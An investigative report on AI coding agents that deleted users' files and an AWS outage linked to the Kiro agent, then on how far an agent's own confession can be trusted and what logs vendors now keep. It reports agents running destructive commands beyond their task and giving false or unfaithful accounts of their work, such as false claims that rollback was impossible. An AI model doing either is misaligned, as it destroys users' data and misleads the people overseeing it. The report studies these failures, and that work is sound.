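Users who have no usable record of their own can only ask the vendor, and several have done so on Google's developer forum. Their accounts are unverified, and none of the threads below contains a finding from Google.

In *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File* (April 2026), Tolochko wrote that Antigravity had removed a key file from his messaging app during a limited change. He thought the agent had probably deleted it but asked Google to check its "internal logs and records", including the command history. A staff member replied that he had passed the complaint to an internal team. Other users asked whether Tolochko had approved the command or set the agent to proceed automatically. He answered that he had never changed the settings and would never knowingly have approved a destructive command, but he had no record to prove it.

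The user who wrote *CRITICAL BUG* lost the contents of a C: drive in July 2026 and asked Google to analyse the account's telemetry (the usage data the program sends to Google). The agent had given its command as `rmdir /s /q \`, which is what the quoting error would leave, but it may have been describing the command after the fact, as Tassos's agent perhaps did. The user's statements about permission also conflict. The original post describes commands running automatically without supervision, while a later one describes frequent permission requests that users learn to approve out of habit. A log of approvals would show whether this command ran automatically or the user approved it.

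Other users had even less evidence. Moe, in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, posted only the agent's admission that a command beginning `cmd /c "rd /s /q"` had been running for more than 16 minutes and had deleted the project's source code. (`rd` is another name for `rmdir`.) The admission omits the path, which an investigator would need. Alves, in *Antigravity Delete My C: Drive*, reported two such losses on two computers, about two months apart. Google's staff gave both users the same reply, that they had escalated the matter for "a thorough investigation", and advised them to file a report through Antigravity.

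Google may well have been able to explain what happened to Tassos. The Gemini model ran on Google's servers, and the requests that followed the deletion would normally have included the command and its output. If Google kept those requests, its staff could have read the command and any error messages without his computer. They would have missed only one step, the harness passing the command to the shell, and they could have repeated it on a test machine with the same version of Antigravity.

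The vendor sometimes depends on the user as well. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a Cursor user reported losing files on a D: drive but didn't include the full command. Cursor recognized the quoting problem in its reply and asked for the exact command and the conversation's identifier as "a forensic datapoint". On its bug form, Cursor also asks for the identifier of a request made with the privacy setting off, presumably because staff can see less when it is on. If a user keeps that setting on and then loses the local database, there may be no copy of the command left.

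## The AWS outage attributed to the Kiro agent, December 2025

On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had played a part in an AWS outage two months earlier. Amazon had launched Kiro in July 2025 and sells it to other companies. Amazon also ran the service that failed, employed the engineer involved and investigated the outage. Outsiders know only what unnamed employees told the newspaper and what Amazon has said in reply.

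### The report and the reply

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's story. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A system used by customers then went down for 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that such changes would normally require.

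A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, in which engineers "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Other employees said the second involved Amazon Q Developer, the assistant whose extension had shipped in July with an instruction to wipe data.

In a reply published on 20 February, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the incident affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected". A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via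 Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A customer-facing system for managing costs | Cost Explorer, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief"; no figure |
| Use of AI | Engineers let Kiro make changes | AI tools were involved, by coincidence |
| Action | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | Neither confirmed nor denied in the published reply |
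| Permissions | Kiro had its operator's permissions | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Approval | No second person had to approve | Kiro asks its user by default |
| Cause | The agent's choice, with nobody intervening | A misconfigured role |
| Second outage | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | Not in AWS |

The two accounts of the permissions are compatible. If the engineer's role was too broad and Kiro worked under that role, Kiro could do more than anyone had intended.

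The deletion is less certain. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's reply didn't address it. A column published four days after the reply, *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), says that AWS has now confirmed the deletion, but none of the AWS statements it quotes does so. The source of the phrase "delete and recreate the environment" is also unclear. If it appeared in Kiro's messages before the deletion, it is good evidence that the agent proposed the step. It could equally have come from Amazon's internal postmortem or one employee's recollection.

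Amazon's remark about approval describes Kiro's default behavior, not how the engineer had configured it that day. CRN still took it to mean the AI hadn't bypassed human engineers. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests someone had switched off the approval prompts, or had approved a plan at the start and then stopped watching.

Amazon's denial of a second outage covered only AWS. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

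### What a cloud activity log can show

AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records which role made a call, when, from what network address and with what settings. It can usually identify the engineer who had taken on the role. If an agent runs on the engineer's own computer, its calls can look the same in the log as commands the engineer typed.

Nobody has published the calls that Kiro made, so take an invented case. An engineer is repairing a cost-reporting service, and this command runs:

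`aws cloudformation delete-stack --stack-name cost-reports`

CloudFormation is the AWS service that builds and removes groups of cloud resources, and its `DeleteStack` call removes one such group. CloudTrail records that call under the engineer's role, but at least four different events could have led to that entry.

| What happened | What the transcript would contain | What the approval record would contain |
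|---|---|---|
| The engineer typed the command | No such tool call | Nothing |
| The engineer told the agent to delete and rebuild the service | A request that names the deletion, then the tool call | A prompt and an answer, or a setting that made them unnecessary |
| The engineer asked for a repair, the agent proposed the deletion, and the engineer agreed | A general request, then the tool call | The text of the prompt, the answer and the time |
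| The engineer asked for a repair, and the agent ran the deletion with prompts turned off | A general request, then the tool call | The setting, and who had chosen it |

Each log entry has a field for the software that made the call, and a coding tool can put its own name there. Many calls within a few seconds also suggest that a program made them, though an ordinary script would leave the same pattern. Even an entry that named Kiro would rule out only the first row.

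An investigator needs both the transcript and the approval record to tell the other three apart, along with the exact wording of the prompt. The February column suggests that Kiro probably asked something vague, such as whether to clean up the environment and make it faster, and that the engineer agreed without asking for details. This is a guess, because AWS wouldn't clarify what Kiro asked or how the engineer answered when the columnist inquired.

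None of Amazon's published statements on the outage mentions a transcript or an approval record, so it isn't known whether the company holds either. It was in an unusually good position to keep them. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes how every chat request from Kiro passes through servers run by the Kiro team on its way to models hosted by AWS. If the same was true in December 2025, the session went through Amazon's systems at both ends. (A later section covers what Kiro lets its customers log.)

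CloudTrail can provide much better evidence for Amazon's explanation than for the employees'. It records changes to roles as well as their use, so Amazon's investigators could probably see who had given this role its permissions, and when. It couldn't have shown them why a person or an agent chose to delete the environment. Investigators who relied mainly on CloudTrail would therefore tend to find a permissions error, whether or not the agent had also made a bad choice.

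### What counts as the cause

Better records wouldn't end the whole dispute, because the two sides also use the word "cause" differently.

One common test for a cause is whether the outage would still have happened if that one thing had been different. With a narrower role, AWS would presumably have refused the deletion and Cost Explorer would have stayed up, so the role was a cause. Cost Explorer would also have stayed up if the engineer had made a small repair by hand under the same broad role, so the agent's choice would be a cause too.

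Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It's true that an outage like this doesn't require an AI agent, but whether this engineer would have deleted the environment without Kiro is a separate and harder question. With the transcript, Amazon could test this by rerunning the session from just before the deletion. Wang and colleagues didn't have the original session, so the harmless result of their rebuild, described earlier, doesn't settle the question.

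Amazon's term "user error" may also cover more than one mistake. A spokesperson told the columnist that the engineer had misunderstood the role: "They thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had." Somebody had also given the role too many permissions, and Amazon hasn't said whether that was the same person. The engineer's misunderstanding matters most if Kiro asked for permission, because someone who believes that a role can't affect the live service has less reason to read a prompt closely.

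In a second dispute, in March 2026, Amazon wrote that only one of a series of failures on its shopping website had involved AI tools. In that failure, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

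By this usage, the cause is the missing control that would have contained the mistake. Engineers have good reason to look for that, since they can fix a control more reliably than they can prevent every mistake. But a better control could have contained almost any error by an agent, so a company that always reasons this way will hardly ever find that an agent caused an outage. The employees' version centres on what Kiro did, so it can leave out the people who gave the agent access and didn't supervise it, although the senior employee did blame the engineers for that.

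### What Amazon changed

Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards" but named only mandatory peer review for production access in its published reply. The Financial Times also reported staff training, but neither measure concerns logging.

In The Decoder's view, adding these measures afterwards was hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. That criticism is weak because a second reviewer is a normal remedy for human mistakes. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have that much access without peer review, with or without AI.

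Peer review also leaves a record of who approved what, but how much that record would help an investigator depends on details Amazon hasn't given. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the review rule covers access by an agent. If reviewers approve only an engineer's access to the production system, and not each command, the record won't show whether anyone approved a deletion that an agent later chose.

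By August 2026 the team that runs Kiro's servers was using an agent to diagnose its own production alarms. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of this agent's tool calls only read data and that the rest can be held back for approval. The agent writes up its diagnosis, and an engineer decides what to do. An agent working this way would put any recommendation to delete an environment in writing before anyone acted on it. Somarouthu doesn't present this setup as a response to the December outage.

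AWS has since begun to make it possible to tell agents from people in its logs, though it hasn't linked this work to Kiro. At its conference in December 2026, it announced a service that gives each agent its own identity and logs its actions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for", and notes that AWS hasn't yet explained how the identities will work with existing roles. That principle wouldn't have prevented the December 2025 outage as Amazon describes it, because the person already had too much access. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, proposed a stricter principle, that an agent "should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions" (Albertson, *Agents at the center*, 2026).

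Companies can already add some of the missing information themselves. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a method for agents that run on engineers' laptops. When an agent starts another program, it usually passes along a few labels, and Claude Code's labels include a session identifier. The company's login system can put this identifier into the credential it issues, and a recent AWS feature copies it into the CloudTrail log. An investigator who finds a deletion in the log could use the identifier to look up the right transcript.

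AWS has built something similar into a service in which agents operate office software on a virtual desktop. *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026) reports that the service records the identities of both the agent and the employee it works for, and captures the screen just before each action. Records like these would have shown whether a call in the Cost Explorer outage came from Kiro or from the engineer. Amazon would still need the approval record to find out what the engineer had agreed to.

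### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check very little of either account. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never released its internal report on the outage. Amazon says it reviews every such incident through a process called Correction of Error, but The Stack found that AWS publishes a full postmortem for only about one incident a year.

The four people who described the outage to the newspaper may not be independent sources. All four may have seen it happen, or they may all have read the same postmortem, in which case any mistake in that document would appear in all four accounts. Amazon, meanwhile, has a commercial interest in Kiro's reputation.

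Customers could check one of the disputed details, how long Cost Explorer was down. A company in the affected region whose software requested cost data every hour would probably have errors in its own records from mid-December. Those records would show roughly how long the interruption lasted, but not whether Kiro was involved. No customer seems to have published such records, and Amazon says none contacted it about the interruption.

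Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To compare the rates, it would have to know which changes agents had made and which people had made, and an ordinary activity log doesn't reliably separate them. If Amazon had no other way to tell them apart, its statement is only weak evidence that AI tools didn't make mistakes more common.

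Some people at Amazon had apparently been sorting incidents this way. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a March meeting about failures of the shopping website. A document prepared for the meeting named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", according to Fortune (2026), but CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The author may have found the claim was wrong, or the company may have found it embarrassing. Reporters who saw the document could tell that the wording had changed but not which version was right.

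Incident databases can also distort the press coverage they draw on. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated summary, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". The newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed the changes, and Amazon hasn't said otherwise. The AI Incident Database's entry includes a blog post, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), whose author had no access to the session beyond news reports. The post states that an AI bot, "Not a human engineer", made the decision that started the outage.

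If Amazon kept a record of the session, it could settle much of this by publishing the engineer's request, the command Kiro proposed, any approval prompt and the answer to it. With names removed, these few lines would probably not reveal anything about customers.

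## How far an agent's own explanation can serve as evidence

After the Replit, Gemini CLI and Antigravity accidents, the press quoted the agent's confession more than any other evidence. Nobody outside Amazon seems to have seen what Kiro wrote about the December outage. An agent can often report correctly what its transcript contains, but it is less reliable about the system it was working in, and outsiders can rarely check what it writes about its motives.

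### How a model produces an apology

When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model answers from the conversation so far, as it does with any other request. *Wink* (2026), a paper on correcting coding agents while they work, writes this as a formula in which the next message depends on the recorded steps so far and any new user input. The model has no separate memory of its earlier computation to look up.

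Suppose the owner of the photo shop asks, "Why did you delete my customers' photos?" The model receives the folder listing, the `rm` command and the question. It might answer that it had assumed `originals` held cached copies, which is a reasonable guess that anyone could have made from the same transcript.

In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The transcript up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and had no particular choice to recall later. When the researchers instead wrote a choice into the context and labelled it secret, both models they tested recovered it in all 160 cases. Likewise, an agent can repeat its reason for running a command if it wrote that reason down beforehand and the text is still in the context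 window; otherwise it has to work out a reason afterwards.

While a model reads text, it computes internal values for every word, which it can use when it writes later words. If it receives the same text again, it computes practically the same values. Some trace of how it arrived at a command may therefore be available when the user asks about it, unless compaction has removed the text or the user has switched models.

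### What the agents' statements were worth

An agent's account usually mixes reports of what the transcript contains, claims about the surrounding system, and claims about motive or state of mind.

| Subject | The agent's statement | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Replit: it ran `npm run db:push` | Plausible, but the transcript isn't public |
| Transcript | Gemini CLI: `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" | Probably wrong, since the files turned up on the C: drive |
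| Transcript | Antigravity: its command seemed to have targeted the top of the D: drive | Fits the empty drive, but the exact command is uncertain |
| System | Replit: a rollback couldn't restore the database | False |
| System | Gemini CLI: security limits stopped it from searching elsewhere | Doubtful, since its shell commands had just moved files out of the folder |
| System | Antigravity: `/q` made the deletion bypass the Recycle Bin | False |
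| Motive | Replit: it "panicked" | No known record could confirm it |
| Motive | Gemini CLI: it "misinterpreted" the moves as successful | Probably wrong, since the moves seem to have succeeded |

Agents' claims about the system were unreliable. A transcript rarely describes backups or permissions, so the model has to rely on its training or on vendor documentation. But these claims are often easy to test, as when Lemkin disproved the one about rollback by trying a rollback.

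An agent may be guessing even when it describes its own transcript. Gemini CLI's model wrote that `mkdir` had "likely" failed, although it probably had the exit code, so it seems to have inferred the failure from the missing folder. The Antigravity agent wrote that it had found the wrong target in its logs. It may have meant the conversation in its context window, or it may have opened a log file, which the transcript would record as a tool call. The public material doesn't show which. The user had already told the agent that the drive was empty, so its statement adds little evidence without the logged command.

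These are only three cases, but agents' ordinary reports have similar faults. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. For example, one agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, although its own directory listing showed 10.

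Yang and colleagues also examined 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. For 56 of these, the records didn't show what was wrong with the original claim, even though the agent had conceded an error. Another 25 presented a cause as established when it wasn't. One agent blamed a particular component for an audio player's silence, although nothing it had observed distinguished that component from other possible causes.

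### The effect of an accusing question

Replit's agent confessed in nearly the same words that Lemkin had used in his question, so the question supplied most of the confession.

A model will even apologize for something that never happened. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation in which the user complained that ChatGPT had advised them a month earlier to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologized, although there had been no earlier conversation.

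Benj Edwards argued against asking chatbots about their mistakes in an August 2025 Ars Technica article, citing the Replit agent's claim about rollback as one example. In his view, a chatbot has no stable self that can inspect its own workings. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, it can't see much of the software around it, and the user's worried or accusing wording steers its answer.

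A later experiment, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), measured how often agents accept false blame by running 14 recent models in Claude Code on 365 tasks. In each scored run, the agent's work was correct, but a message or a file in the project then wrongly blamed it for a later problem. The agent could find evidence supporting its work but couldn't reach the facts that would disprove the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

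Claude Sonnet 5 accepted at least part of the blame in 3.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41% and the small model Qwen-3.5-9B in 68.7%. Grok 4.5's rate varied with the harness, from 29% in Claude Code to 43% in OpenCode. Another model classified whether each agent had accepted blame, and its labels matched those of human experts in 85% of the runs they checked.

These rates show roughly how strongly a confession indicates fault. If an agent always confesses when it is at fault, and also confesses in 41% of cases when it isn't, a confession multiplies the odds of fault by 1/0.41, or about 2.4. Starting from even odds, the probability of fault rises to about 71%. With a false-confession rate of 3.5%, the odds rise about 29-fold and the probability reaches 97%. Real rates will differ because an agent can sometimes check an accusation, and nobody has measured the false-confession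 rate for Replit's agent of July 2025.

Models give in to open pressure more often than they accept a calm false statement about what they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 15 models chose the better of two answers, and the experimenter then thanked them for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the experimenter pressed them to change their minds, the median rate of giving in was 91%. The models tested were mostly older ones, and they were judging answers, not explaining their own actions.

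Wu also found that four of the models accepted the false statement significantly more often when their first reply had contained only the choice and no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. An agent whose reasons have dropped out of the context window may be similarly easy to mislead. In the same study, 50 human participants failed to notice 91% of such swaps, and some justified choices they hadn't made.

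Harsh self-criticism isn't a sign of insight. For *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six models to guess writers' ages, told the models the real ages and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the setup, even partly, in only 4 of 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 was the most fluent at diagnosing its own stereotyping, but in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

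Accusations may also affect what the agent does next. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Sean Goedecke discusses the Replit case and argues that a model continues in the character the conversation has given it, so a long record of admitted failures makes further failures more likely. He recommends a brief, factual correction or a return to the point just before the mistake. He offers no measurements. Mao and colleagues found that after a false accusation, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs, depending on the model. This supports Goedecke's advice but doesn't test his explanation. Before returning to an earlier point, the user should copy the session for any later investigation.

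### The case for asking anyway

Some developers still find the agent's account useful. In the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's loss, reproduced on frontpage, one reader wondered why anyone would ask a model to explain what it did, since it can only play the part of a person answering. A reader called gpm replied that the model can at least read its context window. Some tools hide that text from the user, and when they don't, it may be so long that the model can search it much faster than a person can.

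gpm hoped that asking the model would reveal faults in the tools themselves. He had seen tools that didn't report a command's failure to the model, cut off most of a command's output, or left out a file the user had attached. Another reader, nullc, objected that the model will make up a plausible reason and will explain an invented history just as readily as a real one. The objection is strong against answers about motive, but it doesn't show that a model can't find a command in a real history. gpm expected the model to do a worse job than he would, and took an unexpected answer as a reason to look into it himself.

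The Claude Code deletion of December 2025 supports his view, because Claude found the stray `~/` in the user's log, and anyone with that log could check the finding.

An investigator can question an agent other than the one that caused the accident. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra other agents' reports and the records of those agents' work. It found 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked whether there were any, and 87% when given a guide to common errors and required to give evidence for each judgment. Asking a precise question in a new session also avoids any accusations made in the old one.

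Ordinary software can also help explain an agent's failures. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents that write notes on their own failures before trying again. In 16 simulated household tasks, none of the agent's 121 notes named the object it was supposed to find. When a program extracted signs of failure from the log instead, the share naming the right object rose to 86%. The researchers chose these tasks because the agent kept repeating its mistakes in them, so the zero isn't typical.

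A summary can also mislead by leaving things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined more than 5,000 real coding sessions and found that the agent's final report referred to only about 9% of its actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A useful summary has to omit most of the log, but it may omit the action that matters to an investigator.

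Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also conclude that when an agent departs from its original plan, its report drifts towards that plan. This would be troubling after an accident, but it follows partly from how they measure drift. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log. A report can therefore score as closer to the plan than to the log only if the agent departed from the plan.

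### Can a model add anything to the transcript?

Questioning the original agent has an advantage over questioning another reader of the transcript only if the agent can use information about its own processing that the other reader lacks. Experiments suggest that models sometimes can, but not reliably.

A model's written reasoning often includes information that its answer to the user leaves out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't in 55.4% of these cases, and neither mentioned it in 11.8%, so someone reading only the answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of them.

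Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, which could miss paraphrases and count unrelated uses of words such as "source" and "pattern". A companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), used a different method and found that models acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Stored reasoning from before a deletion is thus better evidence than an apology written afterwards, but it may still omit what influenced the command.

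In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can consult their earlier internal states. He made Claude models appear to have answered with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually called it an accident. But when he inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's processing before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Inserting the pattern afterwards didn't have this effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the visible text.

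The model also made up reasons for having said the word, although Lindsey had chosen it at random. In another test, Opus 4.1 detected and named an inserted concept only about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls this ability to detect concepts "highly unreliable". His tests used single words in an artificial setting.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for useful self-knowledge in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make and explain simple decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the first model's decision about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of similar cases, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. For instance, if the predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the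 explanations would have removed 30% of the errors.

A model's own explanations of its decisions also helped more than explanations from other models that had reached the same decisions, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model can contribute something about itself that an outside reader can't. Still, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The decisions were also much simpler than an agent's choice of one command in a long session, and no angry user was asking the models what they had done.

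In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to perform a decision task much earlier in training than they learned to report accurately how they did it.

### A rule for using the agent's account

An agent's statement about its transcript may guide a search. If the statement includes a command, a path or a time, the investigator should look for that item in the stored transcript and system records, and treat it as fact only after finding it there. Gemini CLI's message that the files had gone to an unknown location would have been a good lead if Gupta had immediately searched the whole drive.

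An agent's claim about the surrounding system should be supported by a test or a system record before anyone relies on it. This matters most when the agent writes that data cannot be recovered, because the user may stop looking for a way to restore it. The user should save a copy of the damaged state before testing a rollback.

An agent's claim about its own motive is only a hypothesis. Reasoning that the agent wrote before the command gives the claim some support, and a rerun with one suspected factor changed, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, gives it more. Without either, a report should present "I panicked" as something the agent wrote, not as the cause.

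Questions should be neutral and specific. "List the commands you ran in the last ten minutes and quote their output" is better than "Why did you delete my database?" Telling the agent to require evidence also helps. When Mao and colleagues told two of the more compliant models not to reverse verified work without new evidence they could check, false confessions fell from 39% of runs to 17%. An investigator could also test the agent by accusing it of something the records show it didn't do. The test should be run in a copy of the session where the agent can't change files, because a false accusation can lead it to do damage.

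The investigator should keep every question with its answer, in order and in full, and record the model's version and any compaction of its context. Otherwise a later reader can't tell which details came from the agent. Replit's agent seemed to admit to deleting a database without permission during a code freeze, but Lemkin had already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze in his question.

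## What coding tools began to record afterwards

Investigators can check an agent's account only against records from the time of the accident, and some coding tools now keep more such records. Gemini CLI began to save its sessions automatically in December 2025, and Claude Code can send a detailed log to a company's own server. But no vendor appears to have linked a change in record-keeping to any of the 2025 accidents. The changes that vendors did link to the accidents prevent or undo damage.

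| Product | Records at the time of the accident | Records in late 2026 | What the vendor linked to the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Chat, checkpoints, up to seven days of database history | Much the same, with up to 28 days of production database history | Separate databases, rollback, a planning mode |
| Gemini CLI | Text in the terminal; optional telemetry | Automatic transcripts, kept for 30 days by default; optional telemetry | Nothing |
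| Amazon Q and Kiro | Optional logging of prompts and replies for business customers | Much the same | A fix to the build service (Q); peer review inside Amazon (Kiro) |
| Antigravity | A conversation history; details unclear | A local transcript; hooks in the command-line version | Nothing |
| Claude Code | Local transcripts, kept for 30 days by default; optional telemetry | The same, with more detail and more control for administrators | Nothing |

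### Replit and Amazon

The features that Replit linked to Lemkin's loss in July 2025 were meant to prevent losses and help users recover from them, not to keep logs. One of them, checkpoints, existed before the accident.

Replit now keeps database history longer for some customers. It keeps 7 days of history for production databases on its Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans. A customer who moves from Pro to Core after an accident therefore loses up to three weeks of evidence.

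But the agent works in the development database, and the only way to restore that database described in Replit's guide is to return to a checkpoint. With the tools in the guide, an owner can't open the database as it stood at any chosen second, so they couldn't find a deletion by repeatedly halving the time range, as described earlier for Lemkin's case. Replit's staff may be able to do more. Since 4 December 2025, Replit has hosted new development databases on its own systems instead of Neon's, and it doesn't describe what history those systems keep.

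AWS mainly added confirmation prompts. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) lists three such changes:

- From 17 July 2025, Amazon Q asked before running `find`, `grep` or `echo`, which an attacker could use to run other code.
- From 29 July, it also asked before `ping` and `dig`, which could leak data through internet name lookups.
- From 1 August, Kiro asked before certain actions involving its own settings files, but only in its Supervised mode.

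AWS credits outside researchers for these changes and doesn't mention the wiping instruction. It had released the compromised Amazon Q extension on 17 July too, but the new prompt wouldn't have stopped that attack, because it was designed to start a separate program with approvals turned off.

Business customers of Amazon Q and Kiro can also log prompts. According to AWS's administrator guides, the log stores users' prompts and the assistant's replies, with times and user identifiers, in the customer's own cloud storage. An administrator has to turn it on, and the Amazon Q version seems to predate the July attack. The guides don't list exit codes or approval decisions as part of the log. After an outage like the Cost Explorer one, the log could show what an engineer asked Kiro to do, but perhaps not whether the engineer approved a deletion.

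### Gemini CLI

Gupta had to copy his session from the terminal because Gemini CLI didn't save a full transcript by default in July 2025. Its optional checkpoint feature saved the conversation only when the agent was about to use one of its file-editing tools, so a `move` command in the shell wouldn't have triggered it.

*Pick up exactly where you left off with Session Management* (Beeson and Wotherspoon, 2025) announced on 10 December that version 0.20.0 saved every session automatically. The saved file contains the user's prompts, the model's replies, summaries of its reasoning, and the input and output of every tool call. Beeson, an outside contributor, wrote much of the code. The announcement presents the feature as a way to resume work after closing the terminal and doesn't mention any accident.

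Saving sessions is still probably the most useful change for investigators in any of these products. A saved session might well have included the exit code of Gupta's `mkdir`, for example.

Gemini CLI later began to delete these files by default. In the December announcement, users could turn on automatic deletion. According to *Session management*, part of Google's current manual, it is now on unless the user turns it off, and it removes sessions, along with their tool outputs and activity logs, after 30 days. The agent can also delete the files because they are in the user's home folder.

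Gemini CLI can send a separate log to another computer through OpenTelemetry, a set of open standards for such data. It had a simpler version of this feature when Gupta used it. Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes the log as off by default. When turned on, it records each tool call's arguments, whether the call succeeded, and whether the user accepted, rejected or changed it, or Gemini CLI accepted it automatically. The manual lists no exit code. The separate log of file operations covers creating, reading and updating files but not deleting them, so an investigator would have to find a deletion among the shell commands.

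Most individual users had the automatic transcripts for only about six months. In May 2026 Google announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and individual subscribers on 18 June, and directed them to a new program, Antigravity CLI. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms the change. Companies with a licence and users paying through an API key could keep using Gemini CLI, and Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* list a new version as late as August 2026.

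### Antigravity

Google hasn't explained what Antigravity stored in November 2025, when Tassos lost his drive. By May 2026 the program was automatically writing a raw transcript of every turn to a local file, according to a developer's blog post, *How Antigravity works* (2026).

A session transcript can be lost even if the agent deletes nothing. In *Antigravity Feature Proposal*, a user reports that Windows crashed during a session and left the transcript full of null bytes, which carry no information. The user asked Google to have the tool write each new version to a temporary file and then rename it, so that a crash would leave a complete older copy. Meanwhile, the user set up a backup every five minutes that kept the ten latest copies. These protect against a crash, but they go back less than an hour, so they could be useless for an accident that someone discovers the next morning.

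Antigravity CLI replaced Gemini CLI for individual users, but its logging is weaker in one respect, because it can't export its activity through OpenTelemetry without an add-on. It does keep a local history of past sessions, which a tool described in SpecStory's *Antigravity CLI* can read. SigNoz's *Google Antigravity CLI Monitoring with OpenTelemetry*, a guide updated in September 2026 by a company that sells monitoring software, therefore overstates the problem when it says the program gives users no record of its work. But the local history is on the same disk as the other files the agent can delete.

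SigNoz suggests filling the gap with hooks, which are small scripts that the agent's software runs at set points, such as after each tool call. Its sample script sends the name of the tool, the model and any error, but not the arguments, so the photo shop's deletion would appear as a shell command with no indication of what it deleted. An administrator could add the arguments, since the hook receives them.

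Another weakness is that the script could not report a command that deleted the user's home folder, because the script is stored there and runs only after a tool call has finished. A hook that ran beforehand would avoid this, but Antigravity requires such a hook to decide whether to allow the command, and an empty answer blocks the command. SigNoz therefore left that hook out.

Antigravity's error reports are also unreliable. SigNoz ran `false`, a command that only returns a non-zero exit code, and Antigravity CLI reported no error. For a related hosted agent, Google documents that the hook receives an error if the command prints to its error output. Some programs print harmless warnings there, and others fail without printing anything, so neither product's error reports can replace the exit code.

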